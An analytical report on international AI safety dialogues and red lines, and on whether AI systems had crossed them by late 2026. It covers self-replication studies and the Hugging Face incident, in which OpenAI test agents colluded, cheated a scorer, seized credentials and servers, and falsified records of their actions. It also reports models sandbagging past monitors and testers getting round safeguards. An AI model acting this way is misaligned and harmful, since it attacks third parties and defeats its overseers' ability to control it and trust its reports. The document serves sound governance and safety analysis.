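The mismatch between the English and Chinese figures is most likely a translation error. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands instead of thousands, which makes it easy to add or drop a zero when translating. The Tsinghua notice describes the English version as the original and the Chinese as an official translation, so the English figures presumably take precedence. Neither version gives a source for its figures. They were probably included for emphasis, which may be why several eminent bilingual scientists overlooked the mismatch.

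The footnotes that define a non-state actor differ in a more important way. The English version covers anyone outside government, alone or in a group, who has the "intent and capacity" to misuse AI. The Chinese version covers anyone who acts without a government's authorisation, whatever the motive. A private hacking company under contract to a ministry falls within the English definition because it is non-governmental, but outside the Chinese one because it has authorisation. The English definition's requirement of capacity is also hard to reconcile with the forecast, which is about actors with "minimal capacity". The Chinese forecast refers instead to actors with extremely limited resources, so a rich but unskilled group might be covered by the English forecast but not the Chinese one.

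Smaller differences mostly make the Chinese version sound more certain. For example, some damage is described as "now likely" in the English but as now hard to avoid in the Chinese. The Ditchley statement had a similar discrepancy over existential risk. A signed bilingual statement is therefore good evidence that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of measures, but poor evidence that they agreed on probabilities, quantities or definitions. Such discrepancies are tolerable in an appeal to governments, but in an agreement on hacking, each side could keep to its own version and the two could still disagree about who had broken the agreement.

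### From loss of control to misuse

Neither version of the London statement uses the phrase "red line". The nearest equivalent is the threshold of cyber capability, but crossing it leads to tests and perhaps a delay rather than the prohibition a red line would impose. The statement mentions loss of control only in its final paragraph, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead" that the trouble in cybersecurity should warn of.

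The Tsinghua notice does not explain the change of subject, but the statement suggests that the reason was urgency. The signatories considered the potential for harm "currently most acute in the cyber domain". They also presented the new subject as a continuation of the old one, writing that they had already warned about abilities outpacing preparation.

The topic probably also appeals because rival governments find it easier to act on a shared outside threat. In September 2025, China's vice foreign minister warned the UN Security Council about terrorist misuse of AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A month after the London meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China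 AI Safety Dialogue* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry described the purpose much more vaguely. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the Brookings collection, argues that each country protects itself by preventing attacks by non-state actors, so doing so is no concession to a rival.

The subject is also easier because it doesn't restrict what governments themselves do. The Beijing red line on weapons, read literally, covered states too. The United States and China could adopt every London recommendation while their own agencies went on developing AI for cyberattacks. The nearest Cold War parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers supported partly because it kept the bomb from other countries. The test ban is a weaker parallel because it restricted the superpowers themselves.

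The threat is less separate from governments than the signatories' language suggests. *Hand and Glove*, a study by the German foreign policy institute SWP of how authoritarian states use non-state hackers, finds signs that the operational divide between state and non-state actors is collapsing. A government that uses a criminal group as a proxy has little reason to help a rival catch that group. Sharing information about vulnerabilities is also awkward, because the other country's intelligence service can exploit a reported flaw until it is repaired. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) describes how the US administration has treated powerful Chinese AI and the worldwide spread of hacking tools as two separate problems. Officials who see China as the first problem may hesitate to treat it as a partner on the second.

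Loss of control received so little space because governments have less idea what to do about it than about misuse. They know how to repair software, check customers' identities and screen DNA orders, but nobody knows how to prove that a capable model is not hiding something. Shared interest does not explain the difference, because rivals want to prevent both dangers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) paired the two: no country wants terrorists to develop a bioweapon easily, and none wants a powerful AI system that lies to its developers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* likewise finds that American and Chinese official concerns converge on systems that their operators cannot reliably control.

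That makes the choice of subject understandable, but the London participants put their effort into an area that was already improving. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The participants also based their plan on test thresholds without mentioning the Shanghai warning about deceptive models, which is as serious a problem for these thresholds as for the Venice ones.

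Their measures also take effect mainly when a developer releases a model, so the release rules would not yet apply to a system that escaped its developers' control during internal testing. The break-ins by the companies' own models later in 2026 showed that this gap mattered in practice.

The signatories are still interested in the older question. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a 2025 warning from Andrew Yao that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed a letter asking developers to keep models with hacking skills in much stricter isolation, according to Karadeglija. The London meeting is better understood as focusing on the most urgent practical problem than as abandoning the red lines, although a second meeting on misuse would make this interpretation harder to defend.

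No sixth meeting appears in the headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter, which follows Chinese AI safety closely, up to 29 October 2026. This does not suggest that the series has ended, because the last two intervals between meetings were about ten and nine months. At that pace, the next meeting would fall in early 2027, close to the date by which the London forecast should have come true.

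## Other formats tried in 2025 and 2026

Many IDAIS participants also pursue the same aims outside its closed meetings. In 2025 and 2026 they signed public petitions and helped write a research agenda in Singapore, while the Pugwash organisation held its own meetings on AI and nuclear weapons. Comparing these efforts gives only a rough idea of what difference the format makes, because their subjects differed too.

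### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and CHAI, which had also helped to organise the Ditchley meeting. They asked governments to agree on international red lines and put them into operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

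The campaign's launch notice, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports that more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed. They included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026 the totals had passed 300 people and 90 organisations. All four scientists who convened IDAIS signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan, Yi Zeng, Dawn Song and Mary Robinson.

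People from the leading American AI companies also signed the Call, none of whom are on the Beijing list of signatories. They included OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. The companies' chief executives did not sign, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, signed as an organisation, whereas its head had signed only for himself in Beijing. Signing a petition takes a few minutes and no travel, which partly explains the longer list. Companies and their staff could also sign more easily because the text does not say what they would have to stop doing.

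The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign deliberately endorses no specific prohibitions. Its organisers explain on their website that scientists and diplomats will have to define them together. They offer examples, some about how people use AI and some about how AI systems behave.

Whether a red line applies to the use of an AI system or to its behaviour affects who has to comply. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* uses the example of surveillance in public places. A line on use would forbid a police force from watching a city's streets with an AI system. A line on behaviour would require the developer to build a system that refuses to do this, no matter who asks or how. Inspectors would enforce the first by investigating the police and the second by testing the system before release.

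The Call is much broader than the Beijing statement because it includes uses of AI. Its examples cover autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, systems that pose as human, and harm to children, none of which the Beijing signatories mentioned. The organisers call red lines the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. That is plausible for self-replication, which no government is known to want, but much less plausible for surveillance and autonomous weapons, because those red lines would restrict governments themselves. All 193 members of UNESCO have accepted a recommendation against mass surveillance, but it is not binding.

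In one example, the campaign's organisers would prohibit systems that can copy or "significantly" improve themselves without human authorisation, and they credit this to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists. Their version is looser than the original Beijing line, which covered every improvement and also required human assistance.

### Where the demand stood in December 2026

The organisers' timetable was less ambitious than their demand. They suggested that states endorse some initial lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define them further at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch them. Even if every step had succeeded, governments would only have been starting treaty talks at the end of 2026, with no working rules in place.

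The campaign reached diplomats. Its organisers report contact with officials from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries within six months. They say the same six dangers came up independently at every workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the organisers convened the workshops and their original appeal had already mentioned several of these dangers.

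On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched a joint statement backed by 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The leaders asked UN members to consider creating a body that would write common standards, help check compliance and convene states once a model passes an agreed threshold. The statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

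The American position was the main obstacle. When the Call was launched, Transformer predicted that US opposition would probably keep it from having much effect on policy. At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, the United States opposed a global regulatory body and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had not signed the Call, asked for international safety standards.

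Governments and seven companies supported a further appeal, announced in Paris on 9 November. The developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, but the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). States that had not yet begun discussions were not going to meet the Call's 31 December deadline for enforceable red lines, and Guterres's schedule ran almost eleven months past it.

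It is hard to say how much the Call contributed to these later appeals. Türk's wording is the closest to the Call's. The 22 leaders cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around test safeguards and broken into real computers, and those incidents probably did more to prompt their statement than the previous year's petition.

The organisers cite the 1997 treaty against landmines as proof that middle-sized countries can make binding rules without the great powers. The precedent is weaker for AI. Each country that joined the landmine treaty did some good by giving up its own mines, but most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, so a treaty without them would directly restrain few frontier developers. Its members could still restrain the others indirectly by denying market access to companies that ignored the rules. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested this for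 the Paris principles in a video message to the Barbados summit, and the Venice signatories had proposed the same penalty in 2024.

### The October 2026 letter on containment

In October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed a much narrower petition. It was a response to that year's break-ins by AI companies' own models, which had escaped from poorly isolated test environments.

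dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt strong containment, and should begin by air gapping the models, which means running them on computers with no connection to outside networks. An international body, set up in consultation with governments and specialists, should standardise safer ways to give such models access to the internet. Developers should report every security incident involving a containment failure to this body, which would keep a record of failures and eventually make the incidents public.

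Air gapping prevents a model from attacking other computers by disconnecting it from them. It also has drawbacks, since a model without a connection cannot do most of the work that customers pay for, and its testers cannot see how it behaves on the real internet. The signatories therefore treated it as a starting point, to be relaxed as better methods became available. Their rule would apply from the first internal test, so it would cover the period before release, which the London recommendations had largely left out.

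The signatories did not blame AI alone. They described some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, and thought that stronger isolation and procedures could have prevented them. This makes the case for common standards easier to accept, because it does not depend on what anyone thinks a model intends. It also weakens the case for a new international body, since a company could fix ordinary security failures without one. The signatories answered that voluntary commitments are not enough. But their three recommendations include no penalty for a company that hides an incident, so a register that relies on self-reporting will miss the failures companies most want to hide.

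The letter shows that petitions can be specific. It has more individual signatories than the Global Call, and an engineer could start acting on its requests the next day. But its signatories were mostly specialists. The Call's included former presidents, economists and an actor, who could more easily support the principle of red lines than a rule about network connections. The difference in numbers also proves little by itself, because the Call's organisers accept only people of significant standing.

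### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government hosted a meeting of more than 100 AI experts from 11 countries in April 2025 and published the result as the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by officials from the agency responsible, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, says the consensus was meant as "a living document". A second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 drew more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and the new edition came out in July.

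At least seven of the fourteen members of the 2026 steering committee had signed an IDAIS statement, including all four IDAIS conveners. The secretariat combined staff from the Singapore agency, Concordia AI in Beijing and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. IDAIS, by contrast, depends on a single American charity, with Chinese partners for particular meetings. Singapore was one of the neutral places that Guest and colleagues had recommended in 2023.

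*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) began as a draft that combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report with other recent lists of research priorities. The steering committee and all the participants commented on it, in writing and in person, and the writers revised it over several rounds to bring out points of broad agreement. This process favours uncontroversial subjects and makes it easier to add a subject than to remove one. The summary for policymakers lists priorities in seven areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, without ranking the areas, so a government with a limited budget would still have to choose among them.

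The 2025 edition organised the research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is, development covers how to specify, build and check a system before release, and control covers how to monitor a system in use and intervene. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth area, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not working. This area includes repairing software faster, reporting incidents and preparing institutions for failures.

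Some of the priorities are specific, such as those for research on open models. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Anyone can retrain an open model, so testing its ordinary behaviour reveals little about what it could do after retraining. The report therefore recommends that testers retrain a model for harm before its release and see what it can then do. It also recommends research into removing dangerous knowledge from trained models, with tests of how easily someone could restore it. The London signatories had suggested filtering such knowledge out of the training data, which Casper and Mindermann consider the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

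Casper and Mindermann describe the text as "not a policy document", and they concentrate on research mainly because rivals can share it with little disadvantage to themselves. They compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information because any crash damages confidence in flying. A prohibition lacks this advantage because it may hurt one company or country more than another. For instance, limits on open models would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, while both could use a better test for such models.

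The choice of format affects how the same proposal is treated. In April 2026 the London signatories asked countries to make the screening of DNA orders mandatory as an immediate priority. A month later the Singapore participants, who included several of the same people, listed screening as a direction for research. Similarly, the Beijing signatories declared that no system should cross certain red lines, while the 2026 edition of the Consensus asks researchers to define "clear, operationalizable red lines" for abilities that undermine human control. This work is useful because the Beijing lines badly need definitions, but it doesn't settle whether anyone will have to obey them.

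The writers acknowledge the limits of this approach. They say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and are held accountable if they don't. They consider the science on child abuse images comparatively mature and see standardisation and adoption as the main difficulty. More research would do little to solve either problem.

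The 2026 edition has a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The report sets out ten principles for managing their risks, with examples of industry practice. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that books flights, for example, should be able to read a calendar but not the company's payroll. Another is interruptibility, which means that people can stop an agent while it is working. The principles are voluntary, but they are slightly closer to rules than topics for future study would be, because they give advice about products already on sale.

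Singapore brought together people IDAIS has had more trouble attracting. Some contributors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, ByteDance, Alibaba, Ant Group and Huawei. Others came from the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea, the European Union's AI Office, India's technology ministry and a Chinese state research academy. Nobody on the list worked for the US government. All contributed as individuals, so no company or ministry had to approve the text in its own name.

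The absence of prohibitions probably helped bring the companies in, but there were other differences. An invitation from a government carries more weight than one from a charity, and Singapore is easier for an American employee to visit than Beijing. Company researchers have signed the Global Call, so they are willing to support red lines in general, but they have been more reluctant to help write specific ones, or have been invited to do so less often.

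### Pugwash's own meetings on AI

Pugwash itself has approached AI mainly through its effect on nuclear weapons. The programme for its November 2025 conference in Hiroshima included an open session on disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons, while the president's address and the dinner speeches were closed (Pugwash, 2025). The organisation has also held a meeting in Beijing titled Nuclear Risk Reduction and Disruptive Technologies.

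Pugwash's most detailed published discussion of AI came from a one-day workshop in Rome on 13 July 2026. Twenty specialists from computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry attended. They discussed the general dangers of AI, its use in nuclear warning and command systems, its possible use in checking compliance with arms agreements, and lessons from earlier agreements on weapons of mass destruction. *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports a range of views and explicitly does not claim a consensus.

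The participants in Rome worried that an official might formally make a nuclear decision that an AI system had in practice made for him. This concern about human control differs from that of the IDAIS signatories, who fear systems that nobody can shut down. For example, a warning system might sort thousands of satellite readings and show an officer the twelve that suggest an attack. He can reject its conclusion, but he has not seen the readings that point the other way. The participants concluded that he needs independent assessments, an understanding of the system, and the authority and time to refuse its advice.

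A faster system does not necessarily save time. If software cuts the analysis of an alarm from ten minutes to two, but staff need eight minutes to check the result, they gain no time. Skipping the check saves time, but staff must then trust a machine that may be wrong. AI may also reinforce what frightened people already believe.

The Rome group thought AI could also support arms control by analysing satellite images, helping to identify possible nuclear tests, and adding to on-site inspections where inspectors have little access. They warned that better tools cannot settle a political dispute when states are unwilling to comply, which fits the experience of the 1963 test-ban talks. They also noted that watching a rival too closely can make both sides less safe. Donald Brennan's 1962 suggestion relied on missiles moving before an inspector's report reached home. AI that tracked mobile missiles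 continuously would remove that delay, and a government that feared losing its missiles might feel pressure to use them early.

The Rome workshop report recommends governing the weaponisation and application of AI instead of regulating all AI development, whereas IDAIS participants have repeatedly asked governments to register large models or training runs. The Rome approach suits nuclear command, where a few governments decide how to use the technology, but it would do little about a model that escaped from a company's laboratory before anyone had chosen an application for it.

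The narrower subject allowed the participants to consider practical measures, including stronger authentication of orders, technical interlocks, limits on software updates that users do not notice, and agreements not to attack nuclear command systems. Some of these measures resemble the lock that Brennan sketched for Soviet participants in 1962. The report also argues that states should agree early that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, even if nobody can yet verify compliance. The larger options included an AI security summit, an international body to set standards, and an industry association for AI safety. The participants particularly valued having people from industry present, because AI companies often know little about nuclear weapons and governments know too little about how commercial AI works.

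The next day, a much more public event began nearby, an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war that Pugwash helped organise. It ran from 14 to 16 July at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, and in Rome. According to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, the laureates met nuclear experts, scientists, religious leaders, and representatives and workers from the AI industry. APLN, a network of nuclear policy specialists in the Asia-Pacific region, sent four members, including Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy (APLN, 2026).

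The participants spent two days on panels and working groups about nuclear command, autonomous weapons and the danger of machines escalating a conflict faster than people can react. On the third day they launched the Rome Declaration, which sets out six principles for AI, nuclear weapons and military competition. The declaration rejects the idea that lasting security can rest on the threat of mutual destruction. That goes much further than the workshop's interlocks and authentication, and would be hard for any nuclear-armed government to accept. But one of the assembly's stated purposes was to build public awareness, and a moral appeal from laureates on papal land suited that purpose better than a list of technical measures.

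### What each format gains and gives up

The Rome workshop offered the best conditions for candour. Twenty people could talk for a day without having to agree on a text, and the published summary does not attribute views to anyone. IDAIS participants also talk in private, but they know they will be asked to sign something at the end, so part of the discussion is likely to become a negotiation over wording. In Singapore more than 100 people worked on one document, and company researchers spoke in front of competitors and regulators. A petition gives most signatories a text to accept or refuse without discussion. Outsiders cannot measure how frankly people spoke at these meetings, so this ranking is based on what the procedures allow.

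Petitions reach the most people. Former heads of government and company insiders signed the Global Call alongside scientists, but this broad group agreed to leave the hardest question for later. IDAIS involved a much narrower group, and the 24 people who met in Beijing did name five red lines, though imperfectly. The October letter combined many signatures with precise demands by dealing with one technical failure that had just occurred. The Pugwash participants could also be precise because nuclear command is a limited subject, and the Singapore participants could because a research priority takes nothing away from anybody.

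The Singapore meeting had the strongest official standing, since a government convened it and staff from several state safety institutes helped with the text. Those staff could take a proposed test back to colleagues who examine frontier models, much as Soviet scientists could take ideas from Pugwash to officials in Moscow. The Global Call was launched at the UN with the support of many former officials, but they can only lobby their successors. IDAIS participants have presented their statements directly to serving Chinese officials. This is a better route into one important government than a petition, though it gives the statements no official status.

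## Whether AI systems had crossed the red lines by late 2026

The Beijing signatories wanted working tests for their five red lines before any system came near them. No agreed tests existed by late 2026, so judging whether systems had crossed the lines means comparing their March 2024 wording with laboratory studies, companies' own reports and one very large security incident. On a literal reading, AI systems had crossed the lines on copying and power seeking. There was no good evidence that any system had crossed the line on deception. Whether any had crossed the lines on weapons and cyberattacks depends on terms the signatories did not define.

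### Copying and self-improvement

Four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were the first to declare that AI had crossed a red line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two AI systems, built on openly released models from Meta and Alibaba, made a live, separate copy of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively. A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves.

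In the larger study, the researchers connected each model to software that let it type commands into a computer, and told it to replicate itself without explaining how. The system had to get access to a target machine, move its own files there, install and start the model, and start the control software so that the copy could take instructions. The copy also had to keep working if the original stopped. Each system had ten attempts. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in one attempt, and a model with 123 billion parameters succeeded in seven.

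Critics replied that this was much easier than what the red line describes. The target was a virtual machine on the researchers' own server, so the systems were moving a working installation there with some adjustments. A frontier model that escaped from its developer would have to run unnoticed on many specialised chips in an unfamiliar data centre. Critics also pointed out that ordinary computer viruses copy themselves, so copying alone cannot make an AI system dangerous.

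Pan and colleagues mainly used open models because a system needs its own files to make an independent copy of itself. A system running on a closed model would first have to steal those files from its developer, and the study did not test that.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests more of the steps a system would need to copy itself in the outside world, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent on 11 such tests, and two frontier models had exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on the new computers and stay there. AISI warns that its tests are simplified versions of the real tasks.

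In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues weighed the Fudan study against AISI's tests. They accepted that the Fudan researchers measured a real form of replication, but read AISI's results as evidence that models still fell short. Because the two sources conflict, they rated the overall evidence "speculative". They considered only models available up to mid-2025, so their rating is of little use for judging the systems of late 2026.

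The Beijing wording requires less than these reviewers do. It forbids a system that is "able to copy" itself without human approval and assistance, and sets no conditions about distance, resistance or detection. The Fudan researchers approved the copying but did none of it themselves. On the plain wording, some small open models had crossed the line by the end of 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting. The signatories probably meant a system that can spread across the internet against opposition, and the published tests do not show that any system could do this.

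The same red line covers self-improvement. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The figures do not show a model building its successor without human help, but the red line does not specify how much help is required, so it is not possible to determine whether AI systems had crossed this part of it.

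### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is relevant to three of the red lines, those on cyberattacks, power seeking and deception.

OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Both had weaker safeguards than its public products, and the research model led the attack. OpenAI ran thousands of copies, or agents, and meant to keep each one isolated from the others and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, found that they could leave each other messages on a shared internal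 service, and began to work together.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of making contact, the agents could produce the expected answer to any task. However, in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had reached the answer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

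Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during six days on its premises. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report, which limited their independence. They say they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions.

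Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found out on 20 July, about a week after the attack had peaked, and said so publicly the next day.

### Two readings of the cyberattack line

The red line on cyberattacks combines an ability with a condition about harm. If the ability to carry out an attack autonomously is enough to cross it, the OpenAI agents did so. People had given them hacking exercises, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and in some of their written reasoning they described the attack as probably unauthorised. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also describes an intrusion that an autonomous system ran from start to finish.

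Even on this reading, it is unclear what counts as one system, because the signatories wrote about "AI systems" without saying how to treat a group of copies. Wijk and colleagues think the 700 agents together did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done. They crossed the line if they count as one system, but if each agent counts separately, some may only have contributed to an attack that none of them could have carried out alone.

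The full wording requires an attack "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and there is much less public evidence of this. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild computers, replace credentials and hire outside specialists, but its disclosure did not give the cost. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, lists economic and reputational harm, also without giving an amount.

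The press reported two sums, but neither measures Hugging Face's loss. Three specialists estimated for Fortune (2026) that the computing power for OpenAI's own investigation, which used AI to search more than seven billion log entries, cost between $4 million and $15 million, depending on whether OpenAI used older or newer chips. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences.

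If regulators had set the threshold for "serious" at $10 million and counted the attacker's clean-up costs, whether the incident crossed the red line would depend on which chips OpenAI had used to read its logs. If they had counted only the victim's losses, there would be no public figure to compare with the threshold.

The two readings can be combined, because the line forbids being "able to" carry out a harmful attack, whether or not the harm happens. The agents obtained administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers. An intruder with that much control could probably have deleted or altered enough to cause serious losses, so the agents very likely had the ability that the line forbids. But this is an estimate of what might have happened, and a company could easily dispute it.

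Other cases also showed this ability. According to AISI, OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. AISI also disclosed an incident of its own in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned attack. Further cases will probably settle whether AI systems have this ability, but they cannot settle how much damage counts as serious.

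### Power seeking and deception

The strongest case for a crossing concerns the power-seeking line, because that line covers actions and the agents' actions are on record. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. They pooled the computing power of test runs that were meant to be separate. From 13 to 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator control of a research cluster there.

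The agents also gained influence over one another. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the message board during its active periods. Others recruited agents that had little budget left and pressed them to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. A few agents refused to take part, calling the attack unethical in their reasoning.

On any reasonable reading, the agents crossed the Beijing line. The word "unduly" applies because nobody had authorised them to control another company's servers, or OpenAI's own. They may have done so only to get a better test score, but the line has no condition about motives. Many researchers expect dangerous power seeking to arise this way, as a means to some ordinary goal.

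The evidence of deception fits the red line poorly, because the line covers only the deception of designers and regulators. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all of them small. But whenever the agents gave a purpose in their reasoning, it was to fool the automated scorer.

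An agent that passes a hacking test by cheating can still mislead its designers, who may overestimate its skill and so misunderstand its capability to cross the line on cyberattacks. However, the agents did not mislead their designers consistently. They wrote their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read, and the investigators saw little interest in disguising it. OpenAI did not know about the attack because it had not been running its monitors on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

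Other research also does not establish a crossing. AISI found that models could deliberately underperform on tests when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but it had not detected any model doing so intentionally during its own testing. Uuk and colleagues rated strategic deception "weakly plausible" based on seven assessments, the largest body of evidence for any of the eight properties they reviewed. Their main doubt was whether models in artificial scenarios were pursuing a goal or only continuing a pattern the prompt had suggested. No system is known to have crossed the deception line, though one that deceived consistently would go unnoticed.

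### Help with weapons

Most evidence on weapons comes from questions and exercises in ordinary biology and chemistry, because running the full experiment would be irresponsible. AISI reports that the best systems scored almost 90 per cent higher than human experts on questions about why laboratory experiments fail. In its internal studies, novices with access to a language model could complete difficult laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed.

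AISI's studies are clear evidence of practical help, but the Beijing red line forbids helping people to "design" weapons of mass destruction. Growing an organism or repairing a failed procedure is a different task from designing a weapon, although an attacker would need to do both. The studies therefore measure something close to the danger the signatories feared, but not exactly what the red line prohibits.

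Developers report their own tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's own threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The first statement is very close to the Beijing phrase "substantially increase the ability of actors", so a strict reader could take it as an admission that the model had crossed the red line. However, Anthropic was judging its own product against its own threshold.

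Safeguards also complicate the verdict, because the signatories did not say whether to judge models with or without them. A customer who uses a protected model should receive much less help than an engineer who uses the unprotected version. By the end of 2025, AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the effort varied widely. Its experts needed ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Nobody can determine whether any model crossed the weapons line until somebody defines "substantially" and decides which version counts.

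### Who treated a crossing as a breach

The Fudan claim got wide publicity but no formal response. The project's website, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, collects supportive quotations from academics and the press, including one from a news report saying that AI had crossed a critical red line. It also quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, which later helped organise the Global Call. Pan and colleagues asked for international governance of self-replication, but they had no official body to refer their finding to.

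OpenAI reacted much more strongly to the events of July 2026, but judged them by its own standards. In its first announcement it called the attack a "security incident", but by late August it was calling it a "warning shot" and evidence that loss of control had become a real possibility. It locked away the research model, paused some training, and required monitoring of the written reasoning in all tests and training runs where powerful models use tools. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police. According to The Decoder, METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Members of the US Congress proposed a bill to require a kill switch. All of these responses fit a serious accident or a crime, and none depended on a claim that anyone had broken the rules agreed in Beijing.

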